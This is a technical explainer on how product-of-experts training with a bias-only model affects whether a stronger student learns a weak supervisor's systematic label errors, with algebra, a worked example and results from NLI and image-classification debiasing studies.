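# Supervisor errors that a bias-only model misses, and whether more capable students learn them

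## Training a student on flawed labels with the help of a bias-only model

Supervised learning fits a model to labeled examples, such as photographs labeled "dog" or exam answers with grades. The labels come from people or other models, and some are wrong. These errors matter most when the model being trained is better at the task than the source of its labels. For example, a grader who cannot follow a proof will still grade it, and a model that fits the grades closely enough will learn the grader's systematic mistakes as well as the mathematics.

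A *weak supervisor* is a person or model that labels training data for a more capable model, the *student*. Some of these *weak labels* are wrong, and the student can learn the supervisor's mistakes. One possible remedy, from research on biased datasets, is to train the student alongside a *bias-only model*, a deliberately restricted model that already predicts some of those mistakes, so that learning them lowers the student's training loss by less.

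### The weak-to-strong setup

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, turned this situation into an experiment. Their concern was future AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check. As a stand-in for the human they used a small model, and for each task they went through three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels (that is, continue its training on the task), then collect its predictions on fresh examples. These are the weak labels.
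2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune the same larger model on true labels instead. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

The three scores combine into one number, the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

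A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

In one small experiment by Burns and colleagues, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A student built on a much stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on those labels and 74.9% when trained on true ones. The student therefore gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 41.5%. A weaker student reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at 57.8%, because it reached only 63.7% when trained on true labels. Comparing students of different strength therefore requires both accuracy and PGR.

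Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting the team tried, but the margin varied a lot. On language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth of it.

### Random and systematic error

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much harm a supervisor does. Suppose a supervisor marks answers right or wrong with 80% accuracy. If its mistakes are random, nothing about an answer predicts them, and a student with enough examples can average them out. But a supervisor with the same accuracy might mark long answers correct too often. Its mistakes then follow a rule, and a student that learns the rule fits the labels better than one that judges every answer properly. A mistake that can be predicted from the input is a *systematic error*.

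Burns and colleagues ran a similar comparison. They started from true labels and flipped enough of them to match a real weak model's error rate, either at random or by a rule that flipped the labels of the longest examples. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training and did not fit the errors. With the length rule, they fitted the errors much faster than they fitted a real weak model's errors. The rule is artificial because it makes the label of every one of the longest examples wrong, and a human grader's errors would not be that regular.

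Real judges do tend to favour longer text, though less consistently. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges compared summaries of 200 articles and chose the longer one in about 74% of the pairs where they picked a winner. That figure probably overstates the error, since the longer summary may be the better one. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a cleaner test, with 50 pairs in which the longer answer adds elaboration but no new facts. One of the five judges, Claude, slightly preferred the shorter version. Length bias is therefore a realistic example of systematic error, but not every supervisor has it.

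### Where bias-only models come from

Bias-only models predate the weak-to-strong experiments by several years. They came from research on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label).

Most of this work uses MNLI, a dataset of 433,000 sentence pairs built from ten genres of written and spoken English and introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). Crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. Four more workers then labelled each pair in the development and test sets, and the majority label matched the writer's intended one 92.6% of the time.

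The trouble came from crowd workers, many of whom contradicted a premise by negating it, which is quick to do. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored about 53% on MNLI and 67% on SNLI, an older dataset that crowd workers wrote in the same way, while always guessing the most common label would score about 35%. Words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" pointed to contradiction. Clark (2020), in *Training Models to Ignore Dataset Bias*, gives an example: "The car refused to start" and "The car did not start" agree, but a model that relies on "not" calls them contradictory.

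Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into an "Easy" part, containing the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a "Hard" part, containing the rest. The best of the three models they tested scored 87.6% on MNLI Easy and 64.1% on MNLI Hard. Later debiasing papers adopted MNLI Hard as a test.

A second shortcut uses both sentences, predicting entailment when they share many words. "The judge was paid by the actor" contains every content word of "The actor paid the judge" and entails it, but "The actor was paid by the judge" has the same overlap and doesn't entail it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training examples that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. They then used templates to generate HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs on which the rule is right half the time. Four models that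 did well on MNLI mostly scored below 10% on the half where the rule fails, even though chance is 50%. BERT, the strongest language model in the comparison, scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.

### The two-stage recipe

Both shortcuts are simple enough for a very limited model to learn. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) and *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) appeared at about the same time, and both describe a two-stage method that uses this fact.

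In stage one, the researcher trains the bias-only model on the ordinary training labels but restricts its input. The input might be only the hypothesis, or only features that describe which words the two sentences share. For questions about photographs, Clark and colleagues gave the model the type of question but not the picture. Such a model can do well only by exploiting the shortcut. The researcher then freezes the model, so its parameters no longer change.

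In stage two, the main model trains on the full input, but the training loss is computed on the two models' joint prediction. This prediction, called a *product of experts*, multiplies their probabilities for each label and rescales the results to sum to one. Only the main model is updated. After training, the researcher discards the bias-only model and uses the main model alone.

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2020), which trains both models at once instead of in stages, illustrates the effect with the premise "The woman is awake" and the hypothesis "The woman is not sleeping". The right label is entailment, but the bias-only model puts 90% on contradiction because the hypothesis contains "not". To bring the joint prediction back to entailment, the main model has to favour entailment strongly, which requires using the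 meaning of both sentences. On the many pairs where "not" does go with contradiction, the joint prediction is already nearly right, so the main model learns little from them.

This method depends on what the bias-only model can represent. He et al. warn that the features a researcher picks may not cover all of a dataset's bias. For instance, a hypothesis-only model cannot detect word overlap between the premise and the hypothesis, because it never sees the premise. In weak supervision, this limit divides a supervisor's systematic errors into *captured* errors, which the bias-only model predicts, and *uncaptured* errors, which it does not.

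### Misleading data and wrong labels

Applying the debiasing recipe to flawed labels is not straightforward, because dataset debiasing deals with training labels that are correct. Gururangan et al. state that crowd workers' habits skew the mix of examples without making any individual example incorrect. He et al. define dataset bias as a link between cue and label that changes at test time. For example, the word "not" predicts contradiction in sentences that crowd workers wrote but stops predicting it elsewhere.

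Under weak supervision, some labels are wrong. If the supervisor labels a long, bad answer "correct", a student that fits this label makes the same mistake even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Burns and colleagues call their setting "a particularly difficult debiasing problem where the bias is unknown". The data can be biased as well as the labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) starts from the observation that weak teachers and the unlabeled data they annotate often both have systematic biases.

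The 261 MNLI pairs that break the overlap rule have correct labels, and the product of experts gives pairs like these more weight in the main model's training. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) state in *Learning from Others' Mistakes* that they use the true labels to identify their restricted model's errors. Labels from a weak supervisor help much less because they contain its mistakes. The student can learn to correct these mistakes only from the long, bad answers that the supervisor labelled correctly and from its own prior knowledge.

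Weak labels also make it harder for the bias-only model to isolate the bias. A model trained on those labels with only the length of each answer as input learns to predict the supervisor's verdicts, not its mistakes specifically. If longer answers are somewhat better on average, the model learns that true pattern along with the bias, and combining it with the student in a product discourages the student from learning either. Separating the two requires some examples with true labels, or outside knowledge of how the supervisor goes wrong.

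Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) come closest to training a student on flawed labels with the help of a bias-only model, in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained a reward model, which predicts which of two replies people prefer and is then used to train a chatbot further. Because annotators may favour longer replies, they combined a main model of 7 billion parameters with a bias-only model of 560 million, and added random noise to the smaller model's input so that it would pick up length more easily than meaning. They report better chatbot replies regardless of length. But human preferences have no answer key, so the result doesn't show how many of the annotators' errors the main model avoided.

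In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) warn about correcting a single bias. They added a simple length penalty, rather than a product of experts, while training a chatbot against a reward model. The replies became shorter, as intended, but the chatbot also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. A length penalty works differently from a bias-only model, but the concern about what a correction leaves untouched is much the same.

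### What "more capable" means

A student can be stronger than its supervisor in capacity or in capability, which are easy to confuse. *Capacity* is how complex a function a model can fit. Researchers often approximate it by the number of parameters, as Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2020) do in *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles*. *Capability* is what a pretrained model can do, which also depends on its knowledge. Two models of the same size have roughly the same capacity, but their capabilities differ if one was trained on far more text.

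Extra capacity and extra knowledge may have opposite effects on a student. Capacity makes it easier to fit a supervisor's odd mistakes, while knowledge makes it easier to find the right answer. Larger models usually have more of both, so comparing a small student with a large one rarely shows whether capacity or knowledge caused a difference in results. The main debiasing experiments on model size date from 2020, and they used correct labels and models such as BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters.

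Recent theory also does not settle whether more capable students learn their supervisors' errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists existing explanations of why students outperform their supervisors: greater capacity, training penalties that discourage complicated fits, and stopping before the student has absorbed the errors. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) summarise the shared idea that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Their proofs cover linear learners and exclude the full fine-tuning that language models usually undergo.

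A bias-only model may capture only some of a supervisor's systematic errors, and views differ on whether more capable students learn the rest. One view is that they do, because a model that can fit subtler patterns will also fit subtler mistakes. The opposing view is that they increasingly resist these errors, because their own knowledge makes the correct answer easier to learn than the supervisor's error. A third view is that the outcome depends on the bias-only model, which can also improve and leave fewer errors for the student to pick up.

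## What the product of experts removes and what it leaves

With yes-or-no labels, some algebra shows which of a supervisor's errors the product of experts prevents the student from learning and which it doesn't. The algebra uses *log-odds*, which convert a probability $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 1.39 and 20% becomes −1.39. The sigmoid function, $\sigma$, turns log-odds back into a probability. Log-odds are convenient because, as Sanh and colleagues point out, multiplying two models' probabilities and renormalizing is the same as adding their log-odds.

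### The loss and its optimum

For some input $x$, let $m$ be the student's log-odds for "yes", let $b$ be the frozen bias-only model's log-odds, and let $y$ be the weak label (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The joint prediction is $\sigma(m+b)$, and the training loss is the cross-entropy between that prediction and the weak label:

$$L = -y\log\sigma(m+b) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1-\sigma(m+b)\bigr)$$

Only $m$ can change during training. The gradient of the loss with respect to it is

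$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = \sigma(m+b) - y$$

Suppose the student can represent any function of the input and has unlimited data. Training then stops changing it once $\sigma(m+b)$ equals the probability that the supervisor labels such an input "yes". Solving for $m$ gives

$$m^*(x) = \log\frac{P(y=1\mid x)}{P(y=0\mid x)} - b(x)$$

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, give the version for any number of labels: the best main model's probabilities are proportional to the true label frequencies divided by the bias-only model's probabilities. ("True" there means the frequencies in the training data, which under weak supervision are the frequencies of the supervisor's verdicts.)

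This formula does not include the correct answer, so the student learns everything that predicts the supervisor's verdict, minus whatever the bias-only model already predicts. Where $b$ is zero, the gradient is $\sigma(m)-y$, as in ordinary training. He et al. and Karimi Mahabadi et al. both derive the same result for more than two labels, for a bias-only model that spreads its probability evenly. An error that the bias-only model misses therefore affects the student's gradient as much as it would without debiasing.

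### Three cases for the gradient

Sanh and colleagues divide training examples into three groups, according to whether the bias-only model is sure and right, unsure, or sure and wrong. Their labels were correct. The same groups exist with weak labels, but "right" then means only that the bias-only model matches the supervisor. The table gives the size of the gradient for an example the supervisor labelled "yes".

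| Bias-only model's probability for "yes" | Gradient when the student is undecided ($m=0$) | Gradient when the student already favours "yes" strongly ($m=5$) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% ($b=3$) | 0.05 | 0.0003 |
| 50% ($b=0$) | 0.50 | 0.007 |
| 5% ($b=-3$) | 0.95 | 0.12 |

Suppose a supervisor approves long answers too readily, and the bias-only model uses length alone. When the supervisor approves a long, bad answer, the bias-only model has already predicted the approval, so the student receives a tenth of the usual gradient, as intended. The student also learns little from long, good answers that the supervisor approves, because the loss treats both cases the same way.

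When an answer is of middling length, the bias-only model gives approval and rejection about equal probability, so the student trains much as it would without the product of experts. If the supervisor approves a wrong answer of that length because it sounds confident, the student gets the full gradient toward approving it too.

The largest gradients come from examples where the bias-only model is confident and the supervisor disagrees with it, such as a long answer that the supervisor rejects. When the supervisor is weak, some of these labels are wrong. If the supervisor rejects a good, long answer because of random error or another bias, the product nearly doubles the gradient from that mistake when the student is undecided, and it keeps pushing the student toward the wrong label long after ordinary training would have stopped.

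The product of experts reweights examples and also changes the prediction at which the student stops learning. Recent papers, such as *UNMASK* (2026) and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), describe the whole effect as down-weighting the examples that the bias-only model predicts confidently, which is a fair account of only the first column of gradients above.

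In a 2019 experiment, Clark and colleagues compared reweighting with the product of experts by adding a token to MNLI hypotheses. The token matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually ruled out one of the three labels. A bias-only model that used this token gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example. Weighting examples by the bias-only model's error therefore gave nearly all of them the same weight, and accuracy on test data with random tokens rose only from 68.1% to 70.4%. The product of experts reached 77.3%, close to the 78.9% of a model trained without the misleading token.

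### A worked example

The following example is invented, and its percentages come from calculation, not from an experiment. A supervisor labels answers "correct" or "incorrect", half of each. Three things about each answer are related to the label:

- the truth, which matches the label 75% of the time (so the supervisor is 75% accurate);
- cue A, say length, which matches it 80% of the time;
- cue B, say a confident tone, which also matches it 80% of the time.

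Among answers with the same label, the three are independent of each other. The bias-only model uses A, so it captures A's influence but not B's.

$T$, $A$ and $B$ stand for the three, and each equals +1 when it points to "correct" and −1 when it points to "incorrect". Because they are independent, their log-odds add. A match rate of 75% contributes 1.10 and one of 80% contributes 1.39, so the log-odds that the weak label is "correct" are $1.10T + 1.39A + 1.39B$. The bias-only model learns $b = 1.39A$, and the product subtracts exactly that term from what the student would otherwise learn.

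Two students can both judge the truth perfectly, but only the second can represent cue B. The table also gives each student's *error agreement*, which is how often the student repeats the supervisor's answer when the supervisor is wrong.

| Student | Training | Log-odds learned | Accuracy against the truth | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot represent B | Ordinary | $1.10T + 1.39A$ | 65% | 80% |
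| Cannot represent B | Product | $1.10T$ | 100% | 0% |
| Can represent B | Ordinary | $1.10T + 1.39A + 1.39B$ | 81% | 64% |
| Can represent B | Product | $1.10T + 1.39B$ | 65% | 80% |
| Can represent B, which matches only 70% | Ordinary | $1.10T + 1.39A + 0.85B$ | 81.5% | 56% |
| Can represent B, which matches only 70% | Product | $1.10T + 0.85B$ | 100% | 0% |

Debiasing works perfectly for the first student. Under ordinary training, A outweighs the truth, so the student goes by length whenever the two conflict. The product of experts removes A and leaves only the truth.

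For the second student, the same procedure with the same bias-only model lowers accuracy from 81% to 65%, ten points below the supervisor's 75%. Performance gap recovered falls from 0.24 to −0.4. Under ordinary training, the two cues disagree on 32% of answers, where they cancel out and the student follows the truth. Once A is removed, it no longer offsets B, and B outweighs the truth by 1.39 to 1.10 on every answer where they conflict.

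The last two rows change only how often B matches the label. At 70%, B's weight is 0.85, which is less than the truth's 1.10, and the debiased student is always right. So the student's ability to represent uncaptured cues does harm only when those cues outweigh the truth.

By the same arithmetic, if the captured cue A were worth less than 0.29 (a match rate of about 57%), it could never change the second student's decisions, and removing it would make no difference. Several weak uncaptured cues can also combine to cause mistakes that none of them would cause alone. Suppose three independent cues replace B, and each matches the label 60% of the time. Each is worth only 0.41, but when all three point the wrong way they add up to 1.22 and outweigh the truth. With these cues, the debiased student scores about 90%, compared with 82% under ordinary training, so debiasing still helps but no longer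 removes every mistake.

The students in the example see the truth perfectly, so they lose nothing when the product removes length as a cue. A real student is often unsure and could lose useful evidence along with the bias.

### Bias-only models that learn too much

A bias-only model that used both A and B would learn $1.39A + 1.39B$, leaving $1.10T$, and the second student would score 100%. If it also used the truth, it would predict everything that can be predicted about the weak labels. The formula would then give the student $m = 0$ on every input, and the student could only guess. In the extreme case described by He and colleagues, the biased model predicts every training label perfectly and the student's gradient is always zero.

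Experiments with correct labels have come close to this second limit. In their 2020 paper on mixed capacity ensembles, Clark and colleagues trained a small general-purpose model by itself, froze it and used it as the bias-only model. The larger model always did poorly, sometimes almost at chance. They thought this was probably because the small model had learned far more than the bias, so the larger one avoided valid ways of doing the task.

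Sanh and colleagues also tried restricted models of several sizes. With the largest, at 41.4 million parameters, the main model scored 97% on the HANS pairs where the word-overlap rule fails but 3% on the pairs where it holds, and 28% on ordinary MNLI, where guessing would give about 33%. The main model had learned to use word overlap backwards rather than to ignore it. Sanh and colleagues note that a stronger restricted model is confidently right on more of the data, so the main model learns mostly from the examples the restricted model gets wrong. The formula for the optimum shows the same reversal, since $m$ has the opposite sign from $b$ whenever $b$ is larger than the log-odds of the label itself.

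Adding more bias-only models can cause the same reversal. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues extend the product to several of them, which in log-odds means subtracting $b_1 + b_2 + \dots$ from the student. This works if each one covers a different cue. But suppose one model in the example above counts words and another counts characters, so that both learn $1.39A$. The product then subtracts $2.77A$ when it should subtract only $1.39A$. The first student ends up with $1.10T - 1.39A$, favours short answers, and is right 35% of the time.

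### The conditional-independence assumption

All of the tidy results in the worked example depend on the three influences being independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues used this assumption in 2019 to justify the product of experts. In log-odds, their derivation says that

$$\text{log-odds}(y \mid x) = \text{log-odds}(y \mid \text{bias}) + \text{log-odds}(y \mid \text{the rest}) - \text{log-odds}(y)$$

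where "bias" means the bias-only model's features and "the rest" means everything else about the input. If this holds, subtracting $b$ leaves the student with what the rest of the input says about the label, which is what the researcher wanted.

The last term, the log-odds of the overall label frequencies, is zero when labels are balanced. Clark and colleagues dropped it in 2019, partly because MNLI's labels are balanced. But if a supervisor approves 80% of answers, the term is 1.39, and a student trained with the plain product will have log-odds that are 1.39 too low everywhere. In their 2020 paper, Clark and colleagues kept the label frequencies as a separate factor to avoid counting them twice.

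Failures of independence are harder to repair, and one kind makes the student over-correct. In another of the 2019 experiments, Clark and colleagues put a token at the start of each hypothesis. The token matched the label with 90% probability on 80% of examples and was random on the other 20%. A second token, at the end of the hypothesis, showed which kind of example it was. The main model could read both tokens, but the bias-only model could read only the first, so it was equally confident on both kinds of example.

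On the examples with a random first token, the token carries no information about the label, but the bias-only model still raises the probability of the class the token indicates. The main model can fit the data only by lowering that probability to compensate. On average, the main model gave the indicated class a probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give it 33%. Its accuracy on test data with random tokens was 71.9%, compared with 63.2% without debiasing and 78.9% for a model trained on random tokens from the start.

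A weak supervisor could easily produce this pattern. For example, it might rely on length only in subjects where it has little knowledge. A length-only model would average its reliance on length across subjects. A student that recognises the subject would then keep part of the length bias in those subjects and acquire a new bias against long answers in the others.

### How captured errors leak through

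In the worked example the label came first and the truth and the cues were independent given the label. That makes the sums easy, but it is backwards as an account of how anyone grades. A grader looks at an answer, reacts to its quality, length and tone, and then gives a verdict. Suppose the supervisor's log-odds for "correct" are

$$2T + 1.5A + 1.5B$$

and that among all answers $T$, $A$ and $B$ are independent, each positive half the time. They are no longer independent once the verdict is known. If the supervisor approved a short answer, then something other than length must have earned the approval, so the answer is more likely to be a good one.

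This matters for what a length-only model learns. It cannot see $T$ or $B$, so it averages over them. For long answers the supervisor's probability of approval is 99%, 88%, 73% or 12%, depending on the other two, and the four cases are equally common. The average is 68%, which is 0.76 in log-odds. The bias-only model therefore learns $0.76A$, although length contributes $1.5A$ to the verdict. The product subtracts 0.76 and leaves the student with

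$$2T + 0.74A + 1.5B$$

About half of the length bias has leaked into the student, even though the bias-only model had the right feature and unlimited data. Without debiasing, the student is wrong whenever both cues oppose the truth, which is a quarter of the time. After debiasing, the two cues still add up to 2.24, more than the truth's 2, so the student makes exactly the same mistakes. If the product had removed all of the length bias, B's 1.5 could not have outweighed the truth, and the student would have been right every time.

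Statisticians call this shrinkage *noncollapsibility*, and *Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) calls it well established for odds ratios. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, illustrate it with an imaginary trial. Treatment multiplies each patient's odds of an outcome by 10, but patients also differ widely in a second characteristic that affects the outcome. The odds ratio between the treated and untreated groups as a whole is only about 1.6. Treatment was assigned at random, so the groups did not differ beforehand, and the drop from 10 to 1.6 comes entirely from averaging probabilities over patients whose odds differ. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, also stress that the shrinkage occurs even when the omitted variable is unrelated to the one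 being studied.

Daniel and colleagues also show that the shrinkage grows with the influence of whatever the model leaves out, which for a bias-only model includes the truth. If the truth's weight in the supervisor's verdict rises from 2 to 4, a length-only model learns only 0.27 of the 1.5. A single-cue model therefore misses more of the bias in a better supervisor. This does no harm here, because a weight of 4 is greater than the weight of both cues combined.

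One remedy is to multiply the bias-only model's log-odds by some factor before adding them to the student's. In the example, any factor between about 1.3 and 2.6 would make the student right every time. But the training loss can't be used to choose the factor, because an unrestricted student can fit the weak labels equally well with any value by adjusting $m$ to compensate.

In 2019, Clark and colleagues tried learning the factor separately for each example. On the dataset with two tokens, the factor fell to almost exactly zero where the first token was random and averaged 1.9 elsewhere, and accuracy rose from 71.9% to 75.8%. On a question-answering dataset, however, the factor shrank to an average of 0.13, so the main model could learn the bias itself. They fixed this by adding a penalty that forces the bias-only part of the prediction to be confident, but they chose its strength using the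 test set. With weak labels, the equivalent would be to choose it using examples with known true answers.

### Calibration

A bias-only model can also misestimate how reliable its cue is. If a model is *calibrated*, the predictions it gives a probability of 80% come true 80% of the time. The product subtracts the bias-only model's log-odds without adjusting them, so it subtracts too much when that model picks the right label but gives it too high a probability.

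In the worked example, the length-only model's confidence should be 80%. If it is 95% instead, or 2.94 in log-odds, the first student is left with $1.10T - 1.56A$, so it chooses the opposite of what length predicts and is right only 35% of the time. At any confidence between about 57% and 92%, the truth still determines the student's answers, and the student is right 100% of the time.

Xiong and colleagues prove a more general version of this for yes-or-no labels, under the same independence assumption. Once the calibration error passes a threshold, the debiased model's agreement with the true rule falls as the error grows. They also prove that the debiased model differs from the best prediction for the training distribution exactly when the bias-only model gives that prediction more probability than the full input warrants. Overconfidence can therefore lower accuracy on ordinary test data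 as well as on data designed to expose the bias.

They then tested whether recalibration helps, using BERT classifiers and correct labels. In FEVER, a model checks a claim against evidence, but the bias-only model saw only the claim. Recalibrating the bias-only model cut its calibration error from 7.1 to 1.7, and the debiased model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 65.9% on a test set built to defeat claim-only guessing. A model trained without debiasing scored 56.5%. On HANS, with a word-overlap model, accuracy rose from 68.1% to 70.7%, but results varied by several points between runs, so that gain is much less certain.

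The method behind these gains can also change which label the bias-only model predicts, and Xiong and colleagues found that it made their bias-only models more accurate. A simpler method that only rescales confidence gave 63.3% on the FEVER test and 69.1% on HANS, so calibration alone seems to account for a smaller improvement. Their results in image classification were inconsistent.

Calibration does not fix the leak described above. The length-only model that learned 0.76 was perfectly calibrated, since the supervisor approves 68% of long answers. But subtracting its probabilities removes all of a cue's influence only if the independence assumption holds.

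### Students that fit every label

The formula for the optimum assumes unlimited data, but in a real training set most inputs appear only once, with one label. For a student flexible enough to fit every example separately, the label is then certain given the input. Its log-odds are infinite, and they stay infinite after subtracting a finite $b$. If trained for long enough, such a student will reproduce every mistake in the training labels, including those the bias-only model captures.

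Research on datasets with rare classes has studied a similar problem, in which a fixed offset is added to a model's log-odds for each class during training. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) proved in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* that, as training drives the loss toward zero, a linear model that can fit all the training data approaches the same boundary between classes with or without these offsets. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor and Carmon, 2025) restates the result, and *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about training for many epochs (passes through the data).

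A bias-only model's log-odds vary from one example to the next, while the offsets in these papers are the same for a whole class. The same reasoning should still apply, because the student's own log-odds keep growing as it fits the labels more closely, and any fixed number added to them becomes negligible. Kini and colleagues also found that offsets help early in training. Whether the product of experts protects a student from captured errors therefore depends partly on when training stops. The debiasing experiments were short by this standard. Sanh and colleagues trained BERT for three epochs, and He and colleagues for eight.

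## What experiments show about biases the bias-only model misses

According to the algebra, a bias-only model removes the cues it captures, but the student can still learn the others. MNLI is useful for testing this because its two well-known shortcuts have separate test sets, MNLI Hard for cues in the hypothesis and HANS for word overlap.

### One bias-only model, two shortcuts

In their 2020 paper, Clark and colleagues trained BERT-base in a product with a hypothesis-only model and tested the resulting model on both test sets. They compared it with ordinary training, with their mixed capacity ensemble, and with the best HANS result from their 2019 paper, which used a bias-only model built for word overlap.

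| Training | MNLI Hard | HANS | Ordinary MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 75.62% | 61.04% | 84.28% |
| Product with a hypothesis-only model | 79.78% | 62.23% | 76.90% |
| Product with a word-overlap model (2019) | not given | 67.92% | not given |
| Mixed capacity ensemble | 77.58% | 64.43% | 83.28% |

Debiasing with the hypothesis-only model added 4.2 points on the test for that model's own bias and 1.2 points on HANS, where debiasing with the word-overlap model had added 6.9. At most about a sixth of the possible gain on HANS carried over. That gain may be noise, because when Sanh and colleagues trained BERT six times without debiasing, its accuracy on the half of HANS where the overlap rule fails had a standard deviation of six points. Clark and colleagues also reused their MNLI Hard settings for HANS, which may tilt the comparison slightly.

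The gain on MNLI Hard came with a 7.4-point drop in accuracy on ordinary MNLI. Clark and colleagues expected some loss, because the bias helps on test data that shares it. The mixed capacity ensemble, whose small model reads both sentences, improved accuracy on both hard sets and lost only one point on ordinary data.

Sanh and colleagues also used a small general-purpose model, TinyBERT, with 4 million parameters. On the half of HANS where the overlap rule fails, BERT scored 26.74% without debiasing and 56.41% when trained in a product of experts with TinyBERT. But accuracy on the other half fell from 98.12% to 81.13%, so accuracy on HANS as a whole rose by only about six points.

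The same product did not improve accuracy on MNLI Hard (76.54%, against 76.96% without it). This is surprising, because TinyBERT seems to have learned both shortcuts. Sanh and colleagues examined 1,000 training pairs on which it was confidently wrong. In 43% it had predicted contradiction for a hypothesis containing a negation, and in another 43% it had predicted entailment for a pair with many shared words. But TinyBERT followed the overlap rule almost without exception, scoring 0.44% on examples where that rule fails, while its 46.65% on MNLI Hard is well above the 33% expected from guessing. A bias-only model can therefore capture one bias almost completely and another only in part.

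Sanh and colleagues also quote a score of 33.30% on the same half of HANS for Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product of experts. Karimi Mahabadi's group built bias-only models from word-overlap features as well as hypothesis-only models, so this score may not show the effect of a hypothesis-only model. The 2020 comparison by Clark and colleagues gives clearer evidence about that effect.

Debiasing can remove some shortcuts less fully than others, even within one family. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) trained BERT in a product of experts with a bias-only model that used word-overlap features. They tested it on HANS pairs for which the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 38.9% to 65.3% on pairs where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order. It rose only from 6.5% to 17.4% on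 pairs where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as in "The singer near the lawyer laughed" and "The lawyer laughed".

### When removing one cue exposes another

In the MNLI experiments, the effect of the uncaptured bias stayed roughly the same. Experiments on images show that an uncaptured bias can also become more harmful. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) built UrbanCars, a dataset for classifying cars as urban types, such as sedans, or country types, such as trucks. They pasted each car onto a background and put a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. The mismatches are independent, so both cues are misleading in only 0.25% of images.

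A ResNet-50 image classifier with ordinary training scored 97.6% on data with the same mix as the training set. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 points on images where only the background was misleading, 11.2 points where only the object was, and 69.2 points where both were.

Li and colleagues then tried four existing debiasing methods, most of which reweight or resample the training images. These methods need labels that identify the misleading cue, so the researchers supplied labels for the background, the object, or both. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in points, when a single cue misleads.

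| Method | Object misleads, only background labelled | Background misleads, only object labelled | Background / object misleads, both labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 11.3 | 15.4 | 15.3 / 11.2 |
| gDRO | 26.9 | 31.4 | 10.9 / 3.6 |
| DI | 27.0 | 36.1 | 2.2 / 1.0 |
| SUBG | 36.4 | 60.2 | 4.7 / 0.3 |
| DFR | 13.6 | 19.1 | 10.7 / 6.9 |

In all eight runs with one set of labels, the loss from the unlabelled cue grew by a factor of 1.2 to 3.9. With both sets of labels, both losses shrank under every method.

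Li and colleagues tested Just Train Twice (JTT), which comes close to using a bias-only model, though they did not test a product of experts. JTT trains a reference model briefly, then trains the main model with extra weight on the examples the reference model got wrong. After one epoch, the reference model had mostly learned the background, and JTT reduced the loss from a misleading background to 8.1 points but increased the loss from a misleading object to 13.3. After two epochs, the reference model relied less on the background and more on the object, and JTT instead increased the background loss to 23.3 points and reduced the object loss to 5.3.

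The gradient helps explain why giving extra weight to examples that contradict one cue can make a student rely more on another. Suppose the background predicts the label correctly in 95% of images, and a student in ordinary training has learned to trust it exactly that much. The student's gradient is then 0.05 on those images and 0.95 on the rest, for an average of 0.095, down from 0.5 before training. Learning the background therefore removes about four-fifths of the gradient that could have taught the student to rely on the object.

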